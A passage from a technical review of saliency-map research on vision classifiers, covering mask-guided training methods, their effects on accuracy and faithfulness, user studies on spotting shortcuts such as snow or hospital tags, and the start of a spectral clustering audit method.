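RRR nearly solves the problem of the patch, which sits outside the digit, but does nothing about colour. The third row is the method from *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019), which penalised the importance of single pixels in its colour test because one pixel can show a colour but not a shape. The last row is Yang and colleagues' own method, which uses a vision-language model to locate the digit. For ColoredMNIST, they reduce the resulting mask to a thin band along the digit's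 edge, which works better than the alternatives because it indicates shape as well as position. But someone has to know that colour is the shortcut before choosing such a mask, and 64.9% is still poor for handwritten digits.

RRR did worse on photographs of skin. Rieger and colleagues tried to use it to stop a network from relying on the coloured patches next to many benign lesions. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 with ordinary training, 0.75 with RRR and 0.89 with their own penalty. Simply leaving the images with patches out of the training data worked about as well as their penalty, with an AUC of 0.88. Because of memory limits, the researchers trained RRR with small batches and a low learning rate, which may have contributed to its poor result.

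### Better overlap without better diagnosis

These tests measure accuracy, but people who use mask training often judge it by the saliency maps. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) checked whether accuracy and the maps improve together.

They first used artificial images in which the number of crosses determined the class and a small box in a corner also indicated the class. At test time the box indicated the wrong class. Here the networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses also did better.

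This relationship broke down on chest X-rays. For pneumonia, the researchers chose the training images so that 90% of the positive cases had the X-ray beam passing through the body in one direction. In the test images, most positive cases had the opposite direction. The IoU in the table compares gradient maps with boxes that experts drew around the signs of pneumonia:

| Training | AUC | IoU |
|---|---|---|
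| No guidance | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, a related gradient penalty | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Surroundings scrambled | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 |

GradMask gave the most plausible maps, but its networks were no better than guessing. ActDiff gave the best diagnoses, though its maps were slightly less plausible than those from ordinary training. It penalises differences between the network's internal activity for the full X-ray and for a copy with the pixels outside the box shuffled, and doesn't use maps in training.

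The direction of the beam changes how the lungs look as well as the shoulders and torso, so it leaves traces inside the boxes too. Penalising everything outside the boxes can't remove this cue. Viviano and colleagues also point out that a network may learn a pattern inside the mask and then respond to a similar pattern elsewhere.

The artificial images produced another mismatch. Networks trained with scrambled surroundings could not have learned what the box meant, and they classified the test images well, but their maps still marked the box. Clark and colleagues later found the same mismatch with watermarks.

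A second X-ray test, on enlarged hearts, was more favourable. Both GradMask and ActDiff improved the maps and the AUC when the hospital was correlated with the diagnosis in the training data. Without that correlation, GradMask raised the IoU from 0.48 to 0.55 but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94, while ActDiff lowered the AUC to 0.63.

Viviano and colleagues doubted that saliency maps could diagnose this kind of failure. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because IoU measures whether a map agrees with the experts, not whether it is faithful. Agreement was a poor guide to how well these networks would do on new data. The datasets were small and the shift between training and test images was extreme, so agreement may be a better guide in milder cases.

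### The same gain from the wrong regions

Even when accuracy improves, the masks may not be the reason. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. In visual question answering (VQA), a network answers a question about a picture. Such networks often ignore the picture and give the most common answer in training for that type of question. The researchers used a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test, so this shortcut fails.

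One existing method, HINT, trains the network to be most sensitive to the regions that people looked at. Shrestha and colleagues repeated it with the wrong regions:

| Regions that training favoured | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% |
| Regions people looked at | 48.2% |
| Regions people ignored | 48.0% |
| Random regions | 48.1% |

A second method gave equally flat results. The human attention data contributed almost nothing to the eight-point gain. Accuracy on the training images fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT, and the researchers suggest that the extra objective merely disrupted the network's memory of common answers. They tested this with a penalty that pushed the score of every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying it to 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

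Human attention had a small effect on which regions the network was sensitive to. When the network trained with human attention answered correctly, its most influential region was among the three most relevant ones only 30% of the time.

A study of mask training therefore needs a control with wrong masks. Without one, a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the network has learned to use the right region. This objection is weaker for the digit results, because a rise from 52.8% to 99.0% is hard to explain by general disruption.

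### Changing the map or changing the input

Researchers can use a mask to constrain a model's maps or to change the images it learns from. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared the two approaches in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the item. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top-left corner, a type of background that went with the item, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. To test whether the networks could name the item without the shortcut, they lowered the match to 10%, which is the rate expected by chance with ten kinds of item.

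Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to use the shortcut, as expected. The more reliable the shortcut was in training, the better they did on images similar to the training images and the worse they did when the shortcut was random.

The researchers then trained networks with four additional objectives. All four use the exact outline of the item, but only two of them involve maps:

| Objective | What training rewards |
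|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Naming the item when everything else is blank |
| Uncertainty | Giving all classes equal probability when the item is hidden |
| Invariance | Low map scores outside the item |
| Alignment | A map that resembles the item's outline |

The Invariance and Alignment objectives raised the share of relevance on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. Uncertainty rarely helped. The accuracy figures are best cases for every objective, because the researchers chose the weight λ to maximize accuracy with random shortcuts.

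Sufficiency helped most with the square and with strongly predictive backgrounds, which both disappear when everything but the item is blanked out. It helped less with the tint, because the tint remains on the item.

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on images with only the item and images with only the shortcut. Their measure is

Φ = A_item − A_shortcut

where each A is the accuracy on one kind of image. A network that is right on 50% of the items alone and 90% of the shortcuts alone has a Φ of −40 points, so the shortcut dominates. The clearest shifts towards the item again came from Sufficiency, and again for the square and the background. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less regular effects.

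This test slightly favours Sufficiency, which trains the network on the same kind of item-only image that the test uses, so some of the rise in A_item may come from familiarity with blank backgrounds. Accuracy with random shortcuts avoids this problem because it is measured on complete images, and it supports the same conclusion.

The improvement in the maps also depended on how the researchers computed them. They had used plain gradient maps during training, and the gains were largest for those maps and two closely related methods, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Gains were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which work by hiding parts of the image. If the networks had come to rely much more on the item, these methods should have shown it too. The difference suggests that part of the 14-point improvement was a change in the gradients that had little effect on the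 networks' decisions.

Faithfulness was harder to predict. The researchers removed pixels in the order the map ranked them and in the reverse order, then scored the map by how much sooner the prediction changed in the first case, giving early changes the most weight. Invariance and Alignment improved this score for some gradient-based maps, but not reliably, and Sufficiency often lowered it. When backgrounds matched 95% of the time, Sufficiency made the network more accurate and more reliant on the item, but all six attribution methods scored lower on faithfulness.

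One reason may be that the score depends partly on the network being explained. If a network relies on one small square, removing that square changes the answer at once, so a map that marks it scores very well. If a network uses the whole shirt, its answer changes gradually as parts of the shirt are removed, so even an ideal map would score lower. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise note that maps of the shortcut-reliant networks could be highly faithful because they marked the square. They suggest that when they combined all four objectives, the maps shifted towards the item more than the network's behaviour did.

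They compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Agreement with a mask may be some evidence that a model is sound if nobody trained the model to agree, but it is much weaker evidence if someone did. Other research has shown more generally that someone can make a model's maps look acceptable without changing the model.

This study uses artificial images and exact masks. The researchers did not include wrong masks as a control, although they propose training towards uninformative masks as future work.

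### Brain tumours

Maps can also become more plausible without any masks in training. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell three types of tumour apart in 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. Their training objective rewarded consistency, meaning that if a scan is flipped or cropped, its Grad-CAM map should flip or crop in the same way. They used radiologists' outlines of the tumours only to score the maps.

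| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency objective |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Pointing Game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of relevance in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps agreed better with the radiologists' outlines, but of the three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one worsened and one stayed the same. All the results come from one random seed, and the differences in faithfulness are no larger than the variation between groups of patients. Akter and colleagues conclude only that better agreement with outlines should not count as better faithfulness.

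It isn't clear that these networks should have maps centred on the tumour. Wallis and Buvat had already shown in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* (2022) that a classifier can identify the tumour type in this collection with high accuracy without any information about the tumour. They attribute this to how radiologists chose which slice of each scan to include. The surrounding anatomy shows where the slice was taken, which depends on the tumour type.

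Pituitary tumours are the most suspicious case. The ordinary networks identified 94.9% of them, but the map peaked inside the tumour only 7.1% of the time. These maps had the best deletion score of the three tumour types, 0.07 compared with 0.39 and 0.69. Removing the pixels they ranked highest, few of which were in the tumour, quickly destroyed the prediction. This is what one would expect if the networks recognised the slice by its anatomy and the maps correctly showed that they did.

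However, a network might stop predicting "pituitary" as soon as a scan looks damaged, wherever the damage is. The low insertion score of 0.43 for these tumours is consistent with that. Removing pixels in random order would help decide between the explanations. If the networks do rely on the anatomy, a training objective that moves the map onto the tumour makes the map less accurate unless the network changes too.

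### When mask training does change the model

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) argues that the problem is the gradient penalty, not the use of masks. RRR controls the gradient only at the training images. A gradient can be zero at one point even though the input matters a little further away, as in the earlier example of the function that rises and then stays flat. A network can therefore satisfy the penalty on every training image and still respond to the shortcut.

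They replace the penalty with the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of the image:

penalty = λ · max_(‖ξ‖ ≤ ε) ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖

Here m is 1 for pixels outside the human mask and 0 for those inside it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. ξ is any change up to size ε, and multiplying it by m ensures that only the irrelevant pixels vary. If the gradient for those pixels stays below δ throughout the neighbourhood, changes to them within that neighbourhood can alter the output by at most δ times the size of the change. This limits the model's behaviour, whereas RRR limits one map per image.

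Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks, so the researchers tried three approximations: random samples, a search for the worst case, and a calculated upper bound. They report the accuracy on whichever group of images the network handles worst, because a shortcut usually fails for some groups and not others. On the photographs of skin lesions, the results were as follows:

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
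|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 51.7% |
| RRR | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| Random samples | 87.3% | 78.2% |
| Search for the worst case | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| Upper bound | 85.4% | 71.5% |

RRR reduced the harm from the shortcut but made the network worse on average, which fits the low AUC that Rieger and colleagues found. The new penalty improved both figures. Results varied between runs, by about 9 points for the upper bound's accuracy on the worst group, so the ranking of the three versions is uncertain. But the approach also beat RRR on the digits with a patch, where the upper bound raised accuracy on the worst group from 85.4% to 94.7%. According to Ghitu and colleagues, masks for a fifth of the training images can be enough.

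Training with masks can reduce reliance on a shortcut when the cue lies outside the mask. The good evidence for this is the accuracy on the worst group, not the appearance of the maps.

Training a network to withstand noise also tends to make its maps more plausible, as Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) note in *EvalAttAI*. The researchers added a faint copy of each map to its image and measured the loss of accuracy. By this test, the maps of noise-trained networks were not generally more faithful. The test may understate how faithful their maps are, since a network trained to withstand noise will also withstand a faint copy of its own map. Still, the result gives no reason to treat the more plausible maps as more faithful.

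### Maps guided by human attention

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, report the strongest result in favour of plausible maps. They left the model unchanged and tuned the attribution method until its maps resembled records of where people looked. The method combines a network's internal activity with its gradients, as Grad-CAM does, but has eight adjustable settings that control how to weight positive and negative values and how much to blur the map.

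For two object detectors that find vehicles and people in road photographs, the tuned maps matched human attention more closely, with a correlation above 0.7, and were also more faithful by most measures. The same settings gave more faithful maps than Grad-CAM on a different image collection with 80 kinds of object.

For two image classifiers, the maps became more plausible but slightly less faithful in most cases. This half of the result is more relevant to the horse classifier and the X-ray networks, which are also image classifiers.

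Liu and colleagues' first experiment helps explain the difference. They used the human attention records as saliency maps and measured how faithful they were to the models. For the detectors, the records were usually more faithful than the maps from existing methods, even though the participants knew nothing about the models. For the classifiers, the records were less faithful than Grad-CAM's maps. Human attention was a useful guide where people and the model relied on similar evidence and the existing maps showed that evidence poorly.

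Even for the detectors, a map's plausibility was only weakly related to its insertion score. Across images, the correlation was 0.18 for one detector and 0.09 for the other, so plausibility accounted for about 3% and 1% of the variation in insertion scores. For both detectors, the correlation between plausibility and deletion score was not significantly different from zero.

The experiments did not include a model with a known shortcut, and there is little reason to expect the gain to carry over to one. If a detector found cars by a tag in the corner, people searching for cars would not look at the tag, so their attention would be a poor guide to what the detector used. If researchers tuned the settings on a sound detector and then applied them to the faulty one, the tag might still stand out, since eight settings can do little to hide it. Tuning them on the faulty detector, however, would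 favor any settings that made the tag fainter.

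## Can people find an unknown shortcut by looking at maps?

Auditors usually don't know in advance which shortcut, if any, a classifier uses. A faithful map helps them only if they notice that it highlights an odd region and conclude that something is wrong with the classifier. Researchers have tested whether people do this by deliberately training faulty classifiers and showing participants the maps.

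### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) reported the best-known of these experiments in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

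Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no maps. Eight answers were right, but the classifier labeled one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw LIME maps of the same photographs and answered again.

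| | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The maps probably helped, but no group answered twice without seeing maps, so some students may have changed their minds just by thinking again. Conditions were also favourable, since the ten photographs included two revealing mistakes and 12 students had thought of the background before they saw any map. The researchers chose students with this training because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations.

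*LIMEtree* (2020) argues that LIME's map may misstate how much the snow matters, because filling a patch of snow with its average colour leaves an off-white area that still looks like snow. The classifier's answers on the 60 photographs don't depend on the map, so they are still evidence that it used the background.

### Predicting what a biased classifier will answer

People can stop trusting a classifier without understanding it. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether maps helped people predict a similar classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs of wolves or huskies with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without maps. The researchers balanced the classifier's right and wrong answers, so recognising the animal helped little.

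Each of the 242 participants studied with one kind of map or with none. One group got maps computed from the picture alone, to check whether any highlighting at all would make people pay more attention. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions:

| Maps during study | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Computed from the picture alone | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
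| Plain gradient | 53.9 | 69.6 | 73.3 |
| Gradient times input | 65.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4 | 72.8 | 73.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Occlusion | 71.0 | 75.7 | 78.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |

Over the three rounds, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps were right 1.34 times as often as people who had seen no maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad maps also improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. These results are stronger evidence than the students' answers because they come from separate groups and a task with right answers. But every photograph had a background to look at, and people were told to search for the classifier's rule.

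The same maps did not help people predict when a network would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show where a network finds its evidence but not what that evidence is. A highlighted ear could matter for its shape or its colour. When the evidence is snow, its location is nearly enough to identify it.

They also found that some of the methods with the best scores on the deletion test were among the least useful to people. The comparison covers only six methods, and deletion scores depend on the filler that replaces the deleted pixels, but it suggests that a map can be faithful and still too hard to read.

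### Photographs with captions

People can also misread maps when they know which cue to consider. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set the caption always named the object, and in others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see whether each had relied on the picture or the text. For cabs, every network had relied mainly on the picture.

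Fifty online workers used Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps to rate how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important cue 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. For the cab network whose training captions were always correct, they wrongly rated the caption as more important than the picture. This false alarm fits what Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks.

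The paper's own method, TCAV, works with concepts instead of pixels. Someone collects examples of a concept, such as images with captions. The program finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates these examples from others, then measures whether moving in that direction raises the class score. TCAV's results agreed closely with the tests on photographs without captions, but someone has to think of a concept before TCAV can test it.

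### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate on skies and forests with no animal in them, so it had learned the backgrounds. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that it could have been using the animals as well.

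The researchers compared maps from 15 attribution methods with two masks that represent the correct answer. The first mask gives all the relevance to the background and none to the animal. The second is the same mask weighted by the method's map of the background alone. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 if the images are identical.

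| Method | Background mask | Mask weighted by the method's own map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added, has one of the lowest scores on the background mask and the highest on the weighted one. The weighted mask is a weak test because a method does well if adding the animal barely changes its map of the background, and even an edge filter could do that. The background mask is a more independent test, but it treats relevance as evenly spread, and a network might use only part of the bamboo. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the background mask, which is reasonable evidence that they marked the background.

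In the second part of the study, 54 people played the role of quality testers at a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. These are the median ratings:

| Maps | Sound classifier | Classifier relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 4 | 2 |
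| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 |

With each kind of map, most participants said that the faulty classifier's maps did not highlight what they expected. Some still recommended the classifier, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people were uncertain and did not clearly reject it. Participants rated a classifier trained with wrong labels lower (medians of 1, 2 and 1), but mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

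### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the person looking at the maps does not know the cue. They planted three cues in separate versions of the training data: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. One task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, and the cue appeared only on the pre-puberty X-rays. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and dog breeds.

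To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they calculated a spurious score:

spurious score = P( prediction with the cue added is c, given that the prediction without it is not c )

where c is the class that had the cue in training. If a network does not call any of 100 X-rays "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes its answer to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and normal if it scored below 0.10 for every cue and class. The score is an intervention and does not involve maps.

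They then used SSIM to make three comparisons:

| Measure | What it compares | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty network's map of an image with the cue, and a mask of the cue | The map marks the cue |
| Cause for concern | The two networks' maps of an image without the cue | The faulty network's map looks normal |
| False alarm | The two networks' maps of an image with the cue | The normal network's map looks faulty |

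A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map with the mask of the cue. For the tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the mask | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

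The faulty network's maps marked the tag, but the normal network's maps resembled the mask of the tag almost as much. With plain gradients, the similarity (SSIM) was 0.65 for the faulty network and 0.56 for the normal one. For dog breeds, it was 0.71 for the faulty network and 0.76 for the normal one, even though the normal network ignored the tag. SSIM is also higher when two images are blank in the same places, which may raise all these values, but it is hard to see how an auditor could use such maps to tell the networks apart.

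Blur was harder to find even for someone who knew about it. On the hand X-rays, the known-signal measure was between 0.13 and 0.21.

The cause-for-concern figures are less convincing. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that maps of images without the tag give no sign of the problem. But they describe an SSIM of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, and three of the four methods fall in that range, so the two networks' maps did differ. Training a network twice can also change its maps, and there is no comparison between two normal networks to show by how much, so we can't tell whether the differences were related to the tag. An auditor with only the suspect network couldn't make such comparisons anyway.

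### The study of 200 people

The study also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not tell the other. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on the same scale of 1 to 5. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores, the training images that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives median ratings:

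| Explanation | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who were not told about possible signals did not conclusively reject the faulty classifier, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who were told, only the group shown TCAV concepts conclusively rejected it. The median rating from participants shown SmoothGrad maps was the same whether or not they had been told.

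The maps still had some effect. People who saw only predictions gave the faulty classifier a 4, as high as any rating the normal one received. Those who saw maps gave it a 3, and the researchers marked this result as statistically significant for participants who were not told. A 3 suggests doubt, but a company could easily go ahead with a classifier that its testers rated in the middle of the scale.

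A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone found the shortcut. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in its pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. So some participants who gave the faulty dog classifier a 3 may have noticed the cue but not minded it.

### Having the right image and the right class

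A saliency map can only score what is in the image. If an X-ray has no hospital tag, the network may classify it from the bones, as it should, and the map will then look ordinary even though the network uses the tag in other X-rays. To find this shortcut from maps, an auditor needs an X-ray that has the tag.

Suppose a share q of the images in a class contain the cue, and the auditor looks at maps of n random images from that class. The chance that at least one image contains the cue is

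P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC had the copyright tag, so ten random horse photographs would have about an 89% chance of including at least one with the tag. If only 2% had carried it, the chance would be 18%. If the shortcut is instead a hospital's tag, and the auditor's images come from a new hospital that doesn't use it, the chance is zero however many maps they inspect.

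The viewer also needs a map for the right class. In the X-ray experiment the tag was evidence for "pre-puberty", so Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map for that class. Someone who already suspects the tag can choose the right image and class, but anyone else has to find that combination by chance.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to rely on a red patch to tell sheep from cows. It classified a sheep without the patch as a cow, and the Grad-CAM map of that photograph did not reveal the problem. The researchers found it by identifying the training image that had most influenced the mistake, then mapping which of that image's pixels mattered. They would have had no mistake to start from if the shortcut had produced only correct answers on the available images.

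A map can sometimes mark the place where a cue is missing, as Grad-CAM did when it highlighted the corner in most of Birchfield's photographs without the white square. But an auditor who didn't know about the square would have to guess what was missing.

### Why some studies are hopeful and others are not

The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) covers 68 user studies of saliency maps and finds the most consistent benefits in tasks such as detecting bias or bugs. It counts both studies by Adebayo and colleagues as successes because participants with maps were less likely to recommend the faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues stressed that participants did not reject it. The ratings fit both descriptions, which differ in how much doubt is needed to count as detection.

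Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what people knew about shortcuts and how easily they could see the cue. Participants in the wolf experiments saw images containing a cue that anyone can name, and were asked how the classifier worked. The students also knew that classifiers can learn such cues. Participants in the blinded part of the dog-breed study were judging whether the classifier was ready for use, and had to think of a shortcut as a possibility themselves.

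People don't always need training in machine learning if the explanation shows something they can read. In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, online workers compared two classifiers of texts about Christianity and atheism. One relied partly on email headers and authors' names. It was more accurate on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new websites (57.3% against 69.0%). After seeing the important words for a few texts, workers were good at picking the classifier that did better on the websites. However, they had a better classifier to compare with, and an auditor often doesn't.

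Visible cues are still hard to find if they overlap with the object. Sixt and colleagues created images of two imaginary animals that differed in the position of their legs. They also made colour predict the class when the leg position was ambiguous. Participants had to say which of five named attributes mattered to the classifier. Chance was 50%, and the percentages of correct answers were:

| What participants saw | All five attributes | Colour |
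|---|---|---|
| Images sorted by the classifier's certainty | 80.8% | 59.2% |
| Images altered to change the classifier's answer | 84.5% | 82.3% |
| Automatically discovered concepts, with regions highlighted | 32.2% | 32.2% |

Participants did worse with the concept explanations than they would have by guessing. The explanations often highlighted the whole animal, so participants could not tell whether its colour, shape or legs mattered. Saliency maps have the same limitation, although this study did not test them. TCAV did better in the dog-breed study, perhaps because a person chooses and names its concepts, whereas participants here had to work out what each highlighted region meant.

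Many participants also expected a relevant cue to hold in every image. They dismissed colour because they had seen blue animals of both kinds, and most who reasoned this way missed the shortcut. Someone using the same reasoning would also rule out the copyright tag, since most of the horse photographs had none.

However, maps can mislead people even when they know the possible cues and can see them, as happened with the workers who compared captions with pictures. According to the 2024 review, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found that maps helped people recognise when a model relied on an artefact, but were less helpful when it did not. The review also reports that AI experts who find one problem in a few maps may stop looking for others.

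### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Several recent user studies don't test whether people can find an unknown shortcut. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people to name an object from its heatmap and a masked image, so maps that show the object do well and a map that correctly highlighted the copyright tag would fail. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students whether a map gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to mark spurious concepts, but its instructions first explained shortcuts, using the example of wolves and snow.

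Müller and Klausing (2026) come closer to the question in *When more precision is worse*, though they used example images instead of heatmaps. They showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, along with a simulated AI's judgments of whether each situation was dangerous. Five other photographs illustrated what the AI had supposedly relied on. For instance, all five showed people at a similar distance from the tracks if it relied on distance, or had the same background if it relied on that.

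An instruction video warned participants that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images. They then rated how well the AI had done, from 0 to 100:

| Feature | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants did not penalise the AI for repeating the background. They rated it slightly higher when it did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only five of the 59 preferred varied backgrounds by at least five points, while 14 preferred identical ones. When distance varied, which suggested that the AI was ignoring the most important feature, people on average gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, in effect rewarding the AI for using a shortcut.

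Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question, namely which features matter for danger rather than which ones the AI was using, and ignored the background because it doesn't matter for danger. The participants were not experts in railway safety or AI, and the AI was not real, so auditors might do better. But the experiment also made the shortcut unusually easy to see by repeating the same scene. A real classifier might instead favour rural scenes or sunny weather, and the example photographs would then share no single background.

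## How can a model be audited for strategies nobody has named?

An auditor who doesn't know which shortcut to look for can't start by removing it, and people who look at maps one at a time often miss shortcuts or misread them. A search therefore has to cover many images at once and leave people with a short list of suspicions to test. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, review a framework called Reveal2Revise, which has four stages: revealing a bias, finding how the network represents it, revising the network and evaluating it again. An audit stops short of revising the network, but needs more care in establishing that the network relies on the cue. One workable order is:

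1. Choose an attribution method by testing it on planted cues.
2. Compute maps for a whole class and group the similar ones.
3. Look for cues that maps show badly, such as size or colour.
4. Find out how many images carry each suspected cue and where the model could have learned it.
5. Change the cue and measure the effect on the output.
6. Decide whether relying on the cue is a fault, given the model's purpose.

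### Choosing the attribution method

An auditor should choose an attribution method using the trial on planted cues that Zhou and colleagues recommend, rather than by how well its maps agree with people. A method that marks the object regardless of what the model does will agree with people best, but it will hide every shortcut that lies outside the object.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) grouped saliency maps to find which images a classifier had handled by a shortcut. Easy-to-read maps did not reliably produce good groups for photographs of faces, while worse-looking maps often did for simple pictures of squares. They suggest that maps need to be consistent for images the model handles in the same way, and distinct from the maps of other images. They give no figures for this, but it is a reason not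 to discard a method because its maps look untidy.

### Grouping the maps of a whole class

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) searches a whole class of images for the different strategies a classifier uses. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in their 2019 paper on Clever Hans predictors. If a classifier recognises some horses by the animal and others by a copyright tag, their saliency maps should fall into separate groups. A person can then look at a few maps from each group instead of hundreds.

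The first step is to compute a map for every image in the class with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The program shrinks each map to 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. It then links each map to the few maps most similar to it, setting w_ij to 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. From these links it builds a table of numbers called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

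W contains the links, and D has the number of links of each map along its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L indicate how many groups there are. To see why, give every map a number x_i. Then

xᵀLx = Σ_(i<j) w_ij (x_i − x_j)²

This sum is zero only if linked maps have the same number. Maps connected directly or through others must then share a number, but each unconnected group can have its own. L therefore has one eigenvalue of zero for every separate group.

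Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the eigenvalues are close to zero instead of exactly zero. The number of small eigenvalues before a sudden jump, called an eigengap, then indicates the number of groups. For example, four maps in two separate linked pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. Joining the pairs with a weak link of weight 0.1 changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.10, 2.00 and 2.10, and the jump after the second still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues normalised L to compare classes with different numbers of images.

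For the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps, there were clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The researchers identified four strategies:

- recognising a horse and rider
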